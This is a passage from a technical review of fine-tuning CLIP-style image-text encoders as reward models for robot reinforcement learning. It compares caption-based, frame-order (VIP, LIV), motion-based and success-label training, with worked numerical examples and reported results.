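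The gain was largest on the hardest task, stacking all three objects, which an arm moving at random achieves less than once in a million steps. The agent learned it before an agent with only the sparse task reward had received any reward. Only the first agent had the language model's subgoals and the CLIP score, so the comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning added. Di Palo and colleagues also used the encoder to search old episodes for moments that fit a new task. When the agent learned three stacking tasks in a row, each took fewer steps than the one before.

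The encoder showed some transfer from simulated to real images. After fine-tuning only on simulator images, it matched the right captions to frames from a video of a person stacking the objects by hand, though the paper gives no accuracy figure. The captions still said "the robot", and the paper presents the match as a sign of generalisation. It may also mean that the encoder ignores the word, because every grasping caption in the training data contained it and no image showed anything else doing the grasping.

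Di Palo and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned on the same objects that appeared in the tasks, and they leave a test on unseen objects to future work. Their policy also received the objects' positions from the simulator instead of camera images. The simulator can check directly whether the red object is on the blue one, so its tasks may not need a language reward at all.

### Captions without the simulator's state

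Outside a simulator, a program cannot look up objects' positions. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, therefore used CLIP to produce them. They had noticed that CLIP recognises which objects are in a picture but not how they are arranged. For example, its score for the description of a yellow object close to a blue one rose as the objects moved closer together, then dropped when they were closest.

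The method starts with images of random arm and object positions. For each object name, such as "red block", a saliency method called Grad-CAM computes a heatmap of the parts of the image that CLIP associates with the name, and the hottest point becomes the object's position. Simple rules then turn the positions into sentences. For example, a block is "on top of" another if the two are close horizontally and the first is higher by less than a set distance. There are nine such relations, including "inside of" and "behind", and some require a second camera. The encoder then trains on the image-sentence pairs with a CLIP-style contrastive loss.

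They compute the reward without a hand-set threshold. The program scores the image against the goal sentence and some wrong sentences, and the reward is 1 if the goal sentence scores highest and 0 otherwise. They found that this worked better than using the score itself as the reward. As in Baumli and colleagues' reward, comparing sentences cancels any shift that affects all their scores equally, so drift in the overall score level doesn't change the reward.

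They tested this reward on three simulated tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing the yellow block to the right of the red one. Averaged over three training runs per task, agents learned about as well with this reward as with one computed from true positions. They also did as well as agents rewarded by a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. The unadapted score failed on all three tasks but succeeded at balancing a double pendulum, where success is visible in the whole picture. This fits the earlier evidence that the unadapted score suits poses.

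The approach produces a false caption when a heatmap peaks on the wrong block, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues show example heatmaps but don't count such mistakes. The user must also name the objects in advance, and the rules only cover where objects are. Mahmoudieh and colleagues mention the state of an object, "such as closed door", as future work, so fixing the door-opening failure that Fu and colleagues describe would require other captions.

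### Captions written by people

In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) adapted CLIP to recordings from a real robot in an office kitchen. Their method, DIAL, uses CLIP to write instructions for recordings that lack good ones, then trains a policy to imitate the recordings. DIAL doesn't use CLIP as a reward, but the experiment is one of the few that compare a fine-tuned CLIP with an unadapted one on real robot images.

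Annotators wrote two descriptions for each of 2,800 episodes, giving 5,600 episode-description pairs. They saw only the first and last frames and wrote how they would tell a robot to get from one to the other. The encoder's image network turns each of these two frames into a vector, and a small added network merges the two vectors into one for the episode. Because this vector covers both frames, it can match a sentence that describes a change, such as "push the chip bag to the left", which a single image cannot show.

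Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned both CLIP networks in batches of 64 for 100,000 steps, so they trained on each pair more than 1,200 times. An encoder can memorise its data with that much repetition, so they kept the version that did best on a held-out 10% of the pairs.

The fine-tuned encoder then ranked 18,719 candidate instructions for each of 80,000 recordings. People checked a sample and found that its top choice was right for 68% of recordings. Unadapted CLIP and a CLIP trained from random weights on the robot data were much less accurate, so the accuracy depended on both web training and fine-tuning on robot data.

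Mahmoudieh and colleagues, in contrast, found that training from scratch worked well. Their sentences combined a few block colours with nine relations, a vocabulary small enough for an encoder to learn from scratch. People's descriptions use a much larger vocabulary, which 5,600 pairs are too few to teach.

Policy success depended on both the accuracy and the number of new labels. Xiao and colleagues tested each policy in 80 trials on 60 instructions it had not seen. Without the new labels, the policy succeeded in 42.5% of trials. The best policy used only instructions to which CLIP gave a probability of at least 0.2, and it succeeded in 60%. Those instructions were 69% accurate. A stricter cut-off of 0.3 raised accuracy to 76% but left fewer than half as many episodes, and the policy succeeded in 56% of trials. With ten instructions for every episode, accuracy fell to 57% and the policy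 succeeded in only 35%, worse than without the new labels.

A reward would need to be more accurate than this. A wrong label does less harm in imitation learning, where the recording still shows someone moving the robot competently, than in reinforcement learning, where it rewards the agent for whatever it happened to do. The operators had also discarded failed recordings, so this CLIP had no examples of failed attempts to learn to distinguish from successes.

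### Driving instructions as captions

*CLIP-RLDrive* (Doroudian and Taghavifar, 2024) used the smallest captioned dataset of the four. The researchers collected 500 images of a simulated intersection without traffic lights and captioned each with a one-sentence instruction to the driver rather than a description of the image, so the dataset already contains a person's view of good driving. They fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer, for 15 passes through the data.

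During training, CLIP picks the sentence that best fits the current image from three, one each for driving slower, keeping speed and driving faster. If the car's action agrees, it receives a bonus of 1.2 times the score on top of the simulator's ordinary reward. They tried this with two standard learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. After training, they ran 100 test episodes:

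| Algorithm | Vehicles on the road | Success without CLIP | Success with CLIP | Time-outs with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 | 70% | 96% | 0% |
| DQN | 3 | 56% | 84% | 0% |
| DQN | 6 | 50% | 72% | 0% |
| PPO | 1 | 78% | 38% | 54% |
| PPO | 3 | 60% | 38% | 42% |
| PPO | 6 | 56% | 26% | 48% |

DQN improved a lot and PPO got much worse. With PPO, the car collided less often than before but frequently failed to finish the turn within 30 seconds. Doroudian and Taghavifar attribute this to the car's jerky driving. The size of the bonus may also have contributed. At a typical score of 0.25, the car earns 0.3 for each of up to 30 decisions, or as much as 9 in total, while reaching the destination earns 2 and ends the episode.

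Their training curves show higher rewards with CLIP for both algorithms, though the curves presumably include the bonus. For PPO, then, the reward rose while true success fell, a sign of false positives or badly weighted rewards in a short training run. They did not test CLIP without fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning on the 500 pairs helped.

### How captions go wrong

The contrastive loss treats the captions of all other images in the batch as wrong for a given image. This assumption is nearly always correct for web data but often fails in a small domain. In a batch of 64 with nine possible captions, each image shares its caption with about seven others.

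Exact repeats of a caption do little harm. If images 1 and 2 both have the caption "the drawer is open", the loss pushes image 1's similarity to the caption above image 2's for the first copy and does the reverse for the second, so the two effects cancel. But the loss can't get near zero, so the loss curve is a poor measure of progress.

Fine-tuning can lower the score of a true caption when two captions word the same fact differently. Suppose an image scores 0.29 against its own caption, "the drawer is open", 0.29 against another image's caption, "the drawer has been pulled out", and 0.24 against a false one. Its own caption gets a probability of only 0.50. To raise that to 0.99, fine-tuning has to lower the second true caption's score to 0.24, the same as the false one's. A reward that used the second wording would then miss this open drawer. The same happens when two captions state different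 facts about one image, such as "the arm is grasping the green object" and "the red object is on the blue one".

There are several fixes, which come from work on image retrieval and classification and not from work on rewards. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the single correct answer with a target shared by all the matches:

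$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]}{\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y_k]}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of pair $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the labels are equal and 0 otherwise. In the drawer example, each true sentence gets a target of one half, which the scores already meet. *Graph-Based Captioning* (2024) reports that when an image has several captions, counting all of them as matches gave better results on every benchmark than picking one at random.

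Another option is to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, so that an image can have any number of matching captions. *FaNe* (2025) does this with a sigmoid loss that adds a learned offset to the scores. The offset sets an absolute level for the scores, which InfoNCE does not, so thresholds might be more stable after this training, but they would still need checking on held-out images.

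Both approaches require knowing which captions match. *Towards a multimodal framework for remote sensing image change retrieval and captioning* (2024) compares the captions and, when two are similar enough, either drops the pair from the loss or counts it as a match. This is risky for stacking, because "the red object is on top of the blue object" and its reverse contain the same words and could easily be judged similar. When a program writes the captions, it can compare the underlying facts instead.

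A batch can also have the opposite problem and lack the wrong caption that matters. Suppose an image of red on blue scores 0.29 for the right sentence, 0.289 for the reversed one and 0.24 for each of two unrelated ones. If the reversed sentence isn't in the batch, the right one gets a probability of 0.99 and the encoder learns nothing about order. If it is, the probability drops to 0.52 and the loss rises from 0.013 to 0.65. NegCLIP, a training method that *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) describes and builds on, adds a copy of each caption with words swapped. It uses the copies only where the loss compares captions for one image. For a reward, it would make sense to also add an image with the two objects exchanged.

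An edited caption can still be true, however. *FineGen* (2026) gives the example of changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog", and checks every candidate against the image before using it as a false caption. This check takes no extra effort with simulator captions.

Finally, a dataset with few phrasings and few objects may teach the encoder less language than its captions suggest. An encoder fine-tuned on Di Palo and colleagues' nine sentences can fit the data by sorting images into nine groups, without learning to understand "put the crimson block on the navy one". A researcher can test this by holding out one object and one phrasing from the fine-tuning data. Descriptions by different people, as in DIAL, provide more variety, but collecting them takes more labour.

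### Newer alternatives to captions

Recent work on robot rewards has mostly moved from captions to other training data. *Preference VLM* (2025) fine-tunes with human feedback. *RoboJev* (2026) trains a larger vision-language model on recordings labelled as successes or failures, then rescales its confidence, but does not test it by training a policy. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025), a paper outside robotics, refines a CLIP reward with a preference loss and keeps the caption loss, InfoNCE, at equal weight so that the encoder doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining.

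*TOPReward* also tested how well its generative models detect success in 279 recorded attempts by real robot arms. It used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A 32-billion-parameter model that was not trained for this task reached 0.965, while Robometer, which was, reached 0.930. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned CLIP.

Contrastive encoders are still faster. Zhang and colleagues measured about 2 seconds per frame for a pipeline in which a generative model first describes the frame, compared with 5 milliseconds for CLIP. Scoring a million training steps one frame at a time would take about 23 days with that pipeline and 83 minutes with CLIP. A fine-tuned CLIP is therefore still attractive when the reward must be computed at every step, but less so when it is computed only at the end of an episode.

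Captions of single images also ignore the order of frames, as *LIV* points out. *RARM* (2026) uses contrastive training without text. It learns from unlabelled videos to score how similar two short clips are, and computes the reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with one reference demonstration.

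## Fine-tuning on demonstrations, using the order of frames

With the caption loss, the obvious way to use a demonstration is to pair its last frame with the instruction, since only that frame reliably shows the finished task. For 250 demonstrations of 50 frames each, this trains on 250 images and discards 12,250. The discarded frames show the approach, the grasp and a half-open drawer. An agent passes through these states while it learns, and an encoder fine-tuned without them may give them almost any score.

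The order of the frames in a demonstration provides labels, so nobody has to describe the images or record the expert's actions. If the expert works steadily towards the goal, every frame is closer to success than the frames before it. A video of 50 frames therefore contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs in which the later frame should score higher. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these pairs hold much less information than 1,225 independent labels would, but they cover the whole episode.

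### The VIP loss

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a loss called VIP in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They developed it on videos of people, without text, and used the last frame of a clip as the goal. Replacing that frame's vector with the vector of the task sentence adapts the loss to language rewards.

The loss builds on a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. Suppose the agent gets -1 for every step before it reaches the goal and 0 from then on, and each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $k$ steps to go, the value is

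$$V = -(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0 at the goal, -1 one step before it and -1.9 two steps before it. The value rises as the goal gets closer, so it can serve as a progress score. Neighbouring frames $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ also have to agree with each other:

$$V(o_t) = -1 + \gamma V(o_{t+1})$$

Estimating such a function normally takes a record of actions, which videos of people lack. Ma and colleagues start from the problem of finding a policy that reaches the goal while staying close to the recorded behaviour. They then switch to the dual problem, an equivalent problem in which the unknown is the value function, and the actions drop out of the formula. Instead of training a separate network for the value, they use the encoder's own similarity $S$ between a frame and the goal. The result, in the notation of the later LIV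 paper, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(o_1)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(S(o_t) + 1 - \gamma S(o_{t+1})\big)\big]$$

The first average runs over the starting frames of clips, and the second over pairs of neighbouring frames.

The term with the starting frame falls as that frame becomes more similar to the goal. It ties the beginning of a video to the goal the video leads to.

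The exponent in the other term is $S(o_t) - (-1 + \gamma S(o_{t+1}))$, the amount by which a frame's score exceeds the value implied by the next frame. Training can reduce this excess by lowering the current frame's score or raising the next one's, so later frames end up with higher scores. Because of the exponential, the steps with the largest excess dominate the average. The starting-frame term weakly pushes the first frame's score up, which limits how far the scores of early frames drop.

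### A video of three frames

In this invented example, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the three frames show the arm at rest, the gripper on the drawer handle, and the open drawer. As in LIV, $S$ is the cosine similarity divided by $1-\gamma$, so a cosine of 0.25 becomes 2.5. Without the division, scores between -1 and 1 could not cover the range of values in a long video.

| Cosine scores in order of time | Excess at step 1 | Excess at step 2 | Loss |
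|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25, 0.24, 0.26 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.20, 0.29, 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.39, 0.29, 0.20 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.81 |

The second row is typical of a fuzzy reward, in which the score dips when the gripper reaches the handle. The excess is 2.5 + 1 - 0.9 × 2.4 = 1.34 at the first step and 2.4 + 1 - 0.9 × 2.6 = 1.06 at the second. The logarithm of the average exponential is 1.21, and the starting frame contributes -0.1 × 2.5 = -0.25. The loss is therefore 0.96, only slightly lower than if every frame had the same score. In the third row, the scores rise steadily and the loss drops to 0.19. The same scores in reverse order give a loss of 1.81.

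Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the loss, because the two terms shift by equal and opposite amounts. Any threshold therefore has to be set afterwards, as with InfoNCE.

The third row matches the values -1.9, -1 and 0 exactly, apart from such a constant, but it does not minimize the loss. Raising the score of the last frame from 0.39 to 0.50 lowers the loss further, to -0.19, because no pair in this short video begins with the last frame and so nothing pushes its score back down. It is therefore safer to treat the trained scores as a ranking than as a count of the remaining steps.

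The final formula in the VIP paper uses distances to the goal instead of similarities, and both distances inside its exponential have the opposite sign from what the preceding step of the derivation implies. Used as written, the formula would push later frames away from the goal. LIV's version has the right signs.

Both papers use the change in score from one frame to the next, $S(o_{t+1}) - S(o_t)$, as the reward. In the third row, the two steps get rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, and in the second row, moving to the handle gets a reward of −0.1. An agent that stands still gets no further reward, whereas with the plain score it would get the same amount at every step. This removes one incentive to keep the gripper beside a closed door, but the agent can still get stuck there if that position scores higher than the positions on the way to the handle.

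### Joining frame order to captions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended VIP to sentences. Their paper also produced the pretrained encoder that Fu and colleagues used for their Meta-world rewards. The simplest extension computes the VIP loss with the sentence $l$ as the goal, and the paper proves a proposition about this language form. Suppose that every video in the dataset is one frame $g$ repeated. Then $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ are both $g$, the exponent becomes $1 + (1-\gamma)S(g,l)$, and the loss reduces to

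$$-\log \frac{e^{(1-\gamma)S(g,l)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[e^{(1-\gamma)S(g',l)}\big]} + 1$$

where the average in the denominator runs over the frames $g'$ of all videos. This is the half of the InfoNCE loss that compares many images with one sentence, plus a constant that has no effect on training. A captioned image is thus a captioned video in which nothing moves, and caption fine-tuning is a special case of fine-tuning on frame order.

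The proof depends on where the frames $g'$ come from. If the average covered only the video that belongs to the sentence, the fraction would always be 1 and the loss would be constant. The order of frames within one video therefore can't teach an encoder which sentence belongs to which video. To learn that, the encoder needs frames from videos that show something else.

The objective that LIV uses for fine-tuning keeps the two jobs separate:

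$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LIV}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}(\text{frames},\, g) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}(g,\, l)$$

Here $g$ is the last frame of the video. The VIP part orders the other frames by their similarity to $g$, and the InfoNCE part brings the sentence's vector closer to the vector of $g$ than to those of the last frames of other videos. If the sentence's vector is close to that of $g$, scoring the frames against the sentence also puts them in roughly the right order. Ma and colleagues give both parts equal weight and found that this worked in all their environments. When they replaced VIP with another time-based loss, training on Meta-world diverged at three of the four weightings they tried.

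### How much frame order helped in LIV

The fine-tuning experiments cover three environments with quite different data:

- **Meta-world:** 50,000 episodes of 20 steps each, which a program recorded by moving the arm at random and labelled with whatever had happened, such as "close drawer".
- **Simulated kitchen:** 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks, or 12,500 frames in total.
- **Real robot:** 100 demonstrations for each of nine tasks, in which a person steered the arm to put toy fruit into containers.

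Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for 10,000 steps in batches of 64 and then tested it in two ways. In the imitation test, they froze the encoder and trained a policy on its vectors to copy the recorded actions. In the planning test, a planner proposed 128 or 200 sequences of actions, predicted the outcome of each one and chose between them by the encoder's reward for the sentence. Only the planning test uses the encoder as a reward. These are the success rates in simulation, in percent, when the starting point was OpenAI's CLIP:

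| Fine-tuning objective | Imitation, Meta-world | Imitation, kitchen | Planning, Meta-world | Planning, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Captions on last frames (InfoNCE) | 16.4 | 14.0 | 30.7 | 3.2 |
| LIV | 33.9 | 26.8 or 33.0 | 45.3 | 15.2 |

Fine-tuning on captions alone improved planning but made imitation worse than no fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the planners judge a sequence only by its last frame, which is what the caption loss trains, while a policy that copies actions needs good vectors for every frame. Plots of the scores along kitchen demonstrations support this. After caption fine-tuning, the last frame and the sentence had almost the same vector, but the scores of earlier frames were uneven. After LIV fine-tuning, the scores rose almost in a straight line. These demonstrations were also used for fine-tuning, so the plots don't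 show whether scores would rise as steadily on new videos.

The VIP loss on images alone gave a success rate of 30.0% in Meta-world imitation but only 14.8% in the kitchen, where the dataset is much smaller and the researchers suspect overfitting. LIV was the only one of the three objectives that helped in both environments. How much it helped in the kitchen is unclear, because two tables in the paper give different success rates for what appears to be the same model, 26.8% and 33.0%.

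LIV fine-tuning also worked with few demonstrations. With 10 demonstrations per kitchen task, imitation succeeded 7.3% of the time using unadapted CLIP and 22.0% using the fine-tuned encoder, the same rate unadapted CLIP reached with 50. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their own pretrained encoder and report a relative improvement of more than 40%, based on one policy per encoder and ten trials per task.

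The best reward came from applying LIV's objective twice, first on a large set of videos of people in kitchens and then on the target domain. Fine-tuning raised its result from 29.7% to 55.2% in Meta-world planning and from 1.3% to 20.0% in the kitchen environment. LOREL, a classifier trained to judge whether a sentence describes the change since the first frame, reached 47.9% in Meta-world. In the kitchen environment, its better version reached 16.8%, which is within the spread of LIV's result.

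Two further checks support the planning results. Ma and colleagues replaced the kitchen instructions with random sentences, and the fine-tuned encoder's success dropped from 20.0% to 0%, so its reward depended on the instruction. Success with the pretrained R3M rose from 8.8% to 12.1%. Its score rises with any large visual change, whatever the sentence. They also let the Meta-world planner search for longer, which gives it more chances to find mistakes in the reward. Success with the fine-tuned LIV encoder rose slightly, from 55.2% to 57.8%, while success with unadapted CLIP fell from 18.2% to 14.7%.

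But the planning test was easier than training a policy by trial and error. In the kitchen, the planner used the simulator to predict outcomes and started from a fixed movement that brought the gripper close to the object. The reward therefore did not have to guide the approach, which is where the raw score failed in the door-opening task. The tests give little evidence about whether an agent learning from scratch could follow the fine-tuned reward all the way to the handle.

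### Expert demonstrations and recorded actions

*Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to make imitation learning more robust. An agent that copies an expert can learn the wrong goal if two goals look alike in the demonstrations. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the far right of the training levels, so the agent may learn to run to the right and miss a coin placed elsewhere.

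ARP scores every frame of the demonstrations against a sentence such as "The goal is to collect the coin". For each frame, it adds up the scores from that frame to the end of the episode, and the policy learns to predict the expert's action from the images and this sum. In a test level, the researchers set a high target for the sum, and the program updates the target after every reward, so the agent gets a signal that changes as it moves towards the coin or away from it. The policy never trains by trial and error on the reward, so it doesn't learn to exploit errors in the reward as a reinforcement learner would.

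To improve the reward, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same demonstrations, training small networks on top of the frozen encoders. They used 500 episodes for CoinRun and 1,000 for each of two maze games, all from expert agents, and fine-tuning took about an hour and a half on one graphics card for CoinRun. The training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}$$

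$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}$ is the frame-order loss with the sentence as the goal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}$ is an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network takes the vectors of two neighbouring frames and of the sentence and predicts which action the expert took between the frames. Background colours and textures don't help predict the action, so the loss should make the encoder ignore them. Unlike VIP and LIV, this loss requires recorded actions. The weight $\beta$ was 1.5 for CoinRun and 2 for the mazes.

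Their printed formula for the VIP loss starts with $+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[S(o_1)]$, where LIV has a minus sign. Minimising the printed formula would push the first frame away from the sentence. The encoder could also reduce the loss by lowering all scores, since the two terms would no longer cancel. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes attraction between the first frame and the goal, as in VIP. It appears in both the preprint and the conference version, and reimplementations should use the minus sign. The paper also sets $\gamma$ to 1 when summing rewards. If the same value applied in this loss, the first term would be zero and its sign would not matter.

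Kim and colleagues report success as a percentage of what an expert agent achieves in the same levels. For CoinRun, the averages are:

| Reward | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, inverse-dynamics loss only | 89.2% | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuned, VIP loss only | 90.3% | 70.4% |
| Fine-tuned, both losses | 90.3% | 72.4% |
| Both losses, smaller encoder trained from scratch | 77.1% | 62.5% |

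Fine-tuning added 9 points on the test levels, mostly from the VIP loss. Adding the inverse-dynamics loss to the VIP loss gained 2 points, less than the 3.5-point spread between runs, so its benefit is uncertain. The overall gain is surprising because the coin is always at the far right in the demonstrations, so an encoder could order every frame correctly by scoring only how far right the agent was. If fine-tuning had taught CLIP only that, it should not have helped when the coin moved. CLIP's earlier training on captions presumably made "coin" easy to learn.

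The control trained from scratch fits this explanation, since its reward did no better on the test levels than frozen CLIP. In the mazes, training from scratch lowered results by only 3 or 4 points on the test levels but by more than 40 on the training levels. The effect was larger in the VIP experiments on a real robot arm. Trained from scratch on about 20 demonstrations per task, the VIP encoder gave 0% success on all four tasks, and the safety system stopped the robot in nearly all trials. With an encoder pretrained on videos of people, the same policy training method succeeded in 60% to 100% of ten trials per task. Fine-tuning on frame order improves a pretrained encoder, but a few dozen demonstrations can't replace the pretraining.

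Fine-tuning mattered more on a robot task in the RLBench simulator, where an arm had to pick up a cup. Kim and colleagues used 100 demonstrations from a scripted policy. They placed the cup within 80% of the table's area during training and in the remaining 20% during testing. Averaged over four training runs, the test success rate was 20.4% for a baseline without the language reward and 50.9% with the reward from fine-tuned CLIP. The reward from frozen CLIP gave no gain over the baseline. The researchers suggest that picking up a cup takes finer control than a game does, which fits the earlier evidence on tasks that depend on contact, though this result comes from only one task.

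Other tests used instructions that did not appear in the demonstrations. In one, the agent had to collect a blue gem instead of the coin. The text-conditioned baseline reached 64.0%, ARP with frozen CLIP 77.1% and ARP with fine-tuned CLIP 79.1%. The two ARP results differ by less than the spread between runs, which was 6.7 points for the fine-tuned version. In a maze with similar-looking distractors, the fine-tuned reward had a somewhat larger lead, 38.4% against 33.3%. Most of the gain on new instructions thus came from adding a language reward, even with frozen CLIP.

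ARP pairs all the demonstrations for a game with a single sentence and leaves out the InfoNCE part of LIV, so training never includes a wrong sentence. An encoder could therefore satisfy the loss with a score that rises in every good-looking episode, whatever the instruction. The results show that any such effect was too small to hurt performance, but it would still be worth repeating LIV's test with random sentences after any fine-tuning of this kind.

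### When later frames are not better

All these methods treat time as a measure of progress, as do Fu and colleagues when they rank frames within an agent's successful episodes. The VIP paper proves the ordering only for optimal paths, where every step brings the agent closer to the goal, and people's demonstrations are rarely that direct.

A pause in a demonstration does little harm. If the expert holds the gripper above the handle for ten frames, the pictures are nearly identical, so the encoder has to give them nearly the same score, and the excess for each pair is close to $1 + (1-\gamma)S$. Training can only reduce that excess by lowering $S$, so the position gets a somewhat lower score than it should. A loss that assigns each frame a target according to its time would handle the pause worse, because it would require different scores for nearly identical pictures, and the encoder might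 learn to use a moving shadow to tell the frames apart.

A retry is worse than a pause. If the expert misses the cup, lifts the arm and tries again, the frames of the arm moving away come after those of the arm at the cup, so the loss pushes their scores up. The effect of one retry among fifty clean demonstrations should average out, but it won't if most demonstrations contain a retry. Removing pauses and retries from the recordings takes some work, though less than labelling every frame.

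Repeated steps cause a problem even when the expert makes no mistakes. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested models that estimate progress from robot videos and found that repeated actions produce nearly identical frames. In a task with eight button presses, the models assigned nearly the same value to every press, so predicted progress stayed flat instead of rising with each one. Giving the models their position in the task cut the error by about four fifths. A contrastive encoder that scores one image at a time doesn't have this information, so fine-tuning can't fix the problem, however many demonstrations it uses.

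The most serious gap in demonstrations is the lack of failures. A demonstration of opening a door never shows the gripper at its end position beside a closed door, because the expert's gripper only gets there by pulling the door open. An encoder that tracks only the gripper can therefore reach a low VIP loss and a good VOC, and only failed attempts in the training data would penalize it.

Recent reward models trained or prompted to predict progress have this weakness. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) learned a language-conditioned reward from a small set of demonstrations and used it to improve robot policies on new tasks. *Position* (2026), which argues for training reward models on bad behaviour, tested that model and GVL, the generative model for which Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced VOC. Both kept assigning rising rewards while the robot was failing. But on simple pick-and-place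 tasks, all the models tested agreed with people's ranking of episodes in 72% to 77% of comparisons, so they often distinguished clearly different outcomes.

*Robometer* distinguishes three kinds of failure: errors that can't be undone, such as dropping or spilling something; episodes in which the robot stalls or moves back and forth; and episodes in which it smoothly does the wrong task. A good progress score should drop sharply in the first case, level off in the second and stay low in the third, but expert demonstrations contain none of these patterns.

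Playing the videos backwards provides some of the missing data. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a model to estimate the progress between two frames, and includes reversed pairs as examples of negative progress. Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on pushing with a stick and basketball, two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model scored failed grasps as partial success. Reversed videos still contain only frames from successful episodes. For example, a door-opening video played backwards shows the door closing, but it never shows the gripper at its final position with the door still closed.

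An agent can also earn a high time-based reward without making progress on the task. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) rewards an agent according to how well the predicted progress of its frames matches their order in time. In one experiment with short episodes, the reward rose steadily during training but the success rate did not. The remedy was to start new episodes from the final state of the best earlier episode once the average reward passed a threshold, so that the agent had to make progress from there.

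### Scoring the change instead of the state

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) avoids the assumption about time by labelling what happens between two frames. A person first breaks the task into an ordered list of motions, ending with the goal state. For opening a drawer, the list is "reach drawer handle", "hook drawer handle", "pull the drawer" and "drawer is opened". CLIP receives the images from before and after an action together and picks the phrase that fits best. The reward is that phrase's position in the list divided by the list's length, so the four phrases earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An action that fits none of them counts as unwanted and earns 0.

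This should handle the parked gripper better than scoring single images does. An arm that has stopped beside a closed drawer isn't reaching, hooking or pulling, so it should earn nothing. Retries are also not a problem, because reaching for the handle earns the same reward the second time as the first.

CLIP normally takes one image, so Dang and Edelkamp doubled its input channels to fit a pair of frames, copying the first layer's weights and halving them. They then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 frame pairs for each task. They collected the pairs from well-trained policies, poorly trained ones and random actions, because the encoder must recognise unwanted motions as well as useful ones, and demonstrations don't show the unwanted ones.

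Dang and Edelkamp trained agents on six Meta-world tasks, with three runs each, and compared four rewards. The motion reward worked best when a program computed it from the simulator's exact positions. The version that used only images outperformed the benchmark's default reward and a fine-tuned CLIP that scores single images against a description of the goal, as in the work of Mahmoudieh and colleagues. The image-only version was sometimes much worse than the one with exact positions, which Dang and Edelkamp attribute to wrong predictions by the encoder. They report these results as learning curves.

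In simulation, a program can use exact positions to label whether the arm is reaching or pulling, but on a real robot someone would have to supply these labels, and 100,000 per task is far more than the demonstration methods use. Someone must also write the list of motions for each task, which Dang and Edelkamp expect to become impractical for complicated tasks. Recognition errors can still mislead the agent. If CLIP mistakes a gripper sliding past the handle for one pulling it, the agent gets a reward of 0.75 for every such step without moving the drawer.

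## Training on small sets of labeled successes and failures

A success label takes far less work than a list of motions. For a drawer-opening task, a person watches a recording, or only looks at its last frame, and marks whether the drawer ended up open. Training on these labels teaches the encoder to tell an open drawer from a closed one, the distinction the reward depends on, as long as the failures include some where the gripper stopped beside a closed drawer.

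### From a score to a probability of success

A label can apply to a frame, a clip or a whole episode. A frame classifier can reward the agent at every step, but one image may not show whether the gripper is holding the cup or is only in front of it. An episode classifier sees more frames but gives a single reward at the end. *RoboJev*, a generative model with 27 billion parameters, judges whole episodes. On recordings from labs that contributed no training data, its ROC-AUC was 0.890 with ten frames per episode and 0.776 with only the final frame from each camera. A CLIP that scores one image at a time also has to judge without the earlier frames.

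To turn a CLIP score $s$ into a probability of success, the researcher adds a scale $\kappa$ and an offset $b$ and trains with the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa s + b)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\big[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With $\kappa = 100$ and $b = -27$, a frame that scores 0.29 gets a success probability of 0.88. If the frame shows an open drawer, the loss is 0.13. If it shows the gripper beside a closed drawer, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the score. Without $\kappa$ and $b$, the probability could only range from 0.27 to 0.73.

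The reward is then 1 when $p$ exceeds a threshold. *PAKT* (2026), a method for training robots on assembly tasks such as inserting a memory module, uses a threshold of 0.85. It trains a separate classifier for each of its four tasks on top of a frozen image network, with no text input. This works for a fixed list of tasks, but each new task needs new labels and a new classifier. With an image-text encoder, one classifier can cover many task sentences.

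### Calibrating the probabilities

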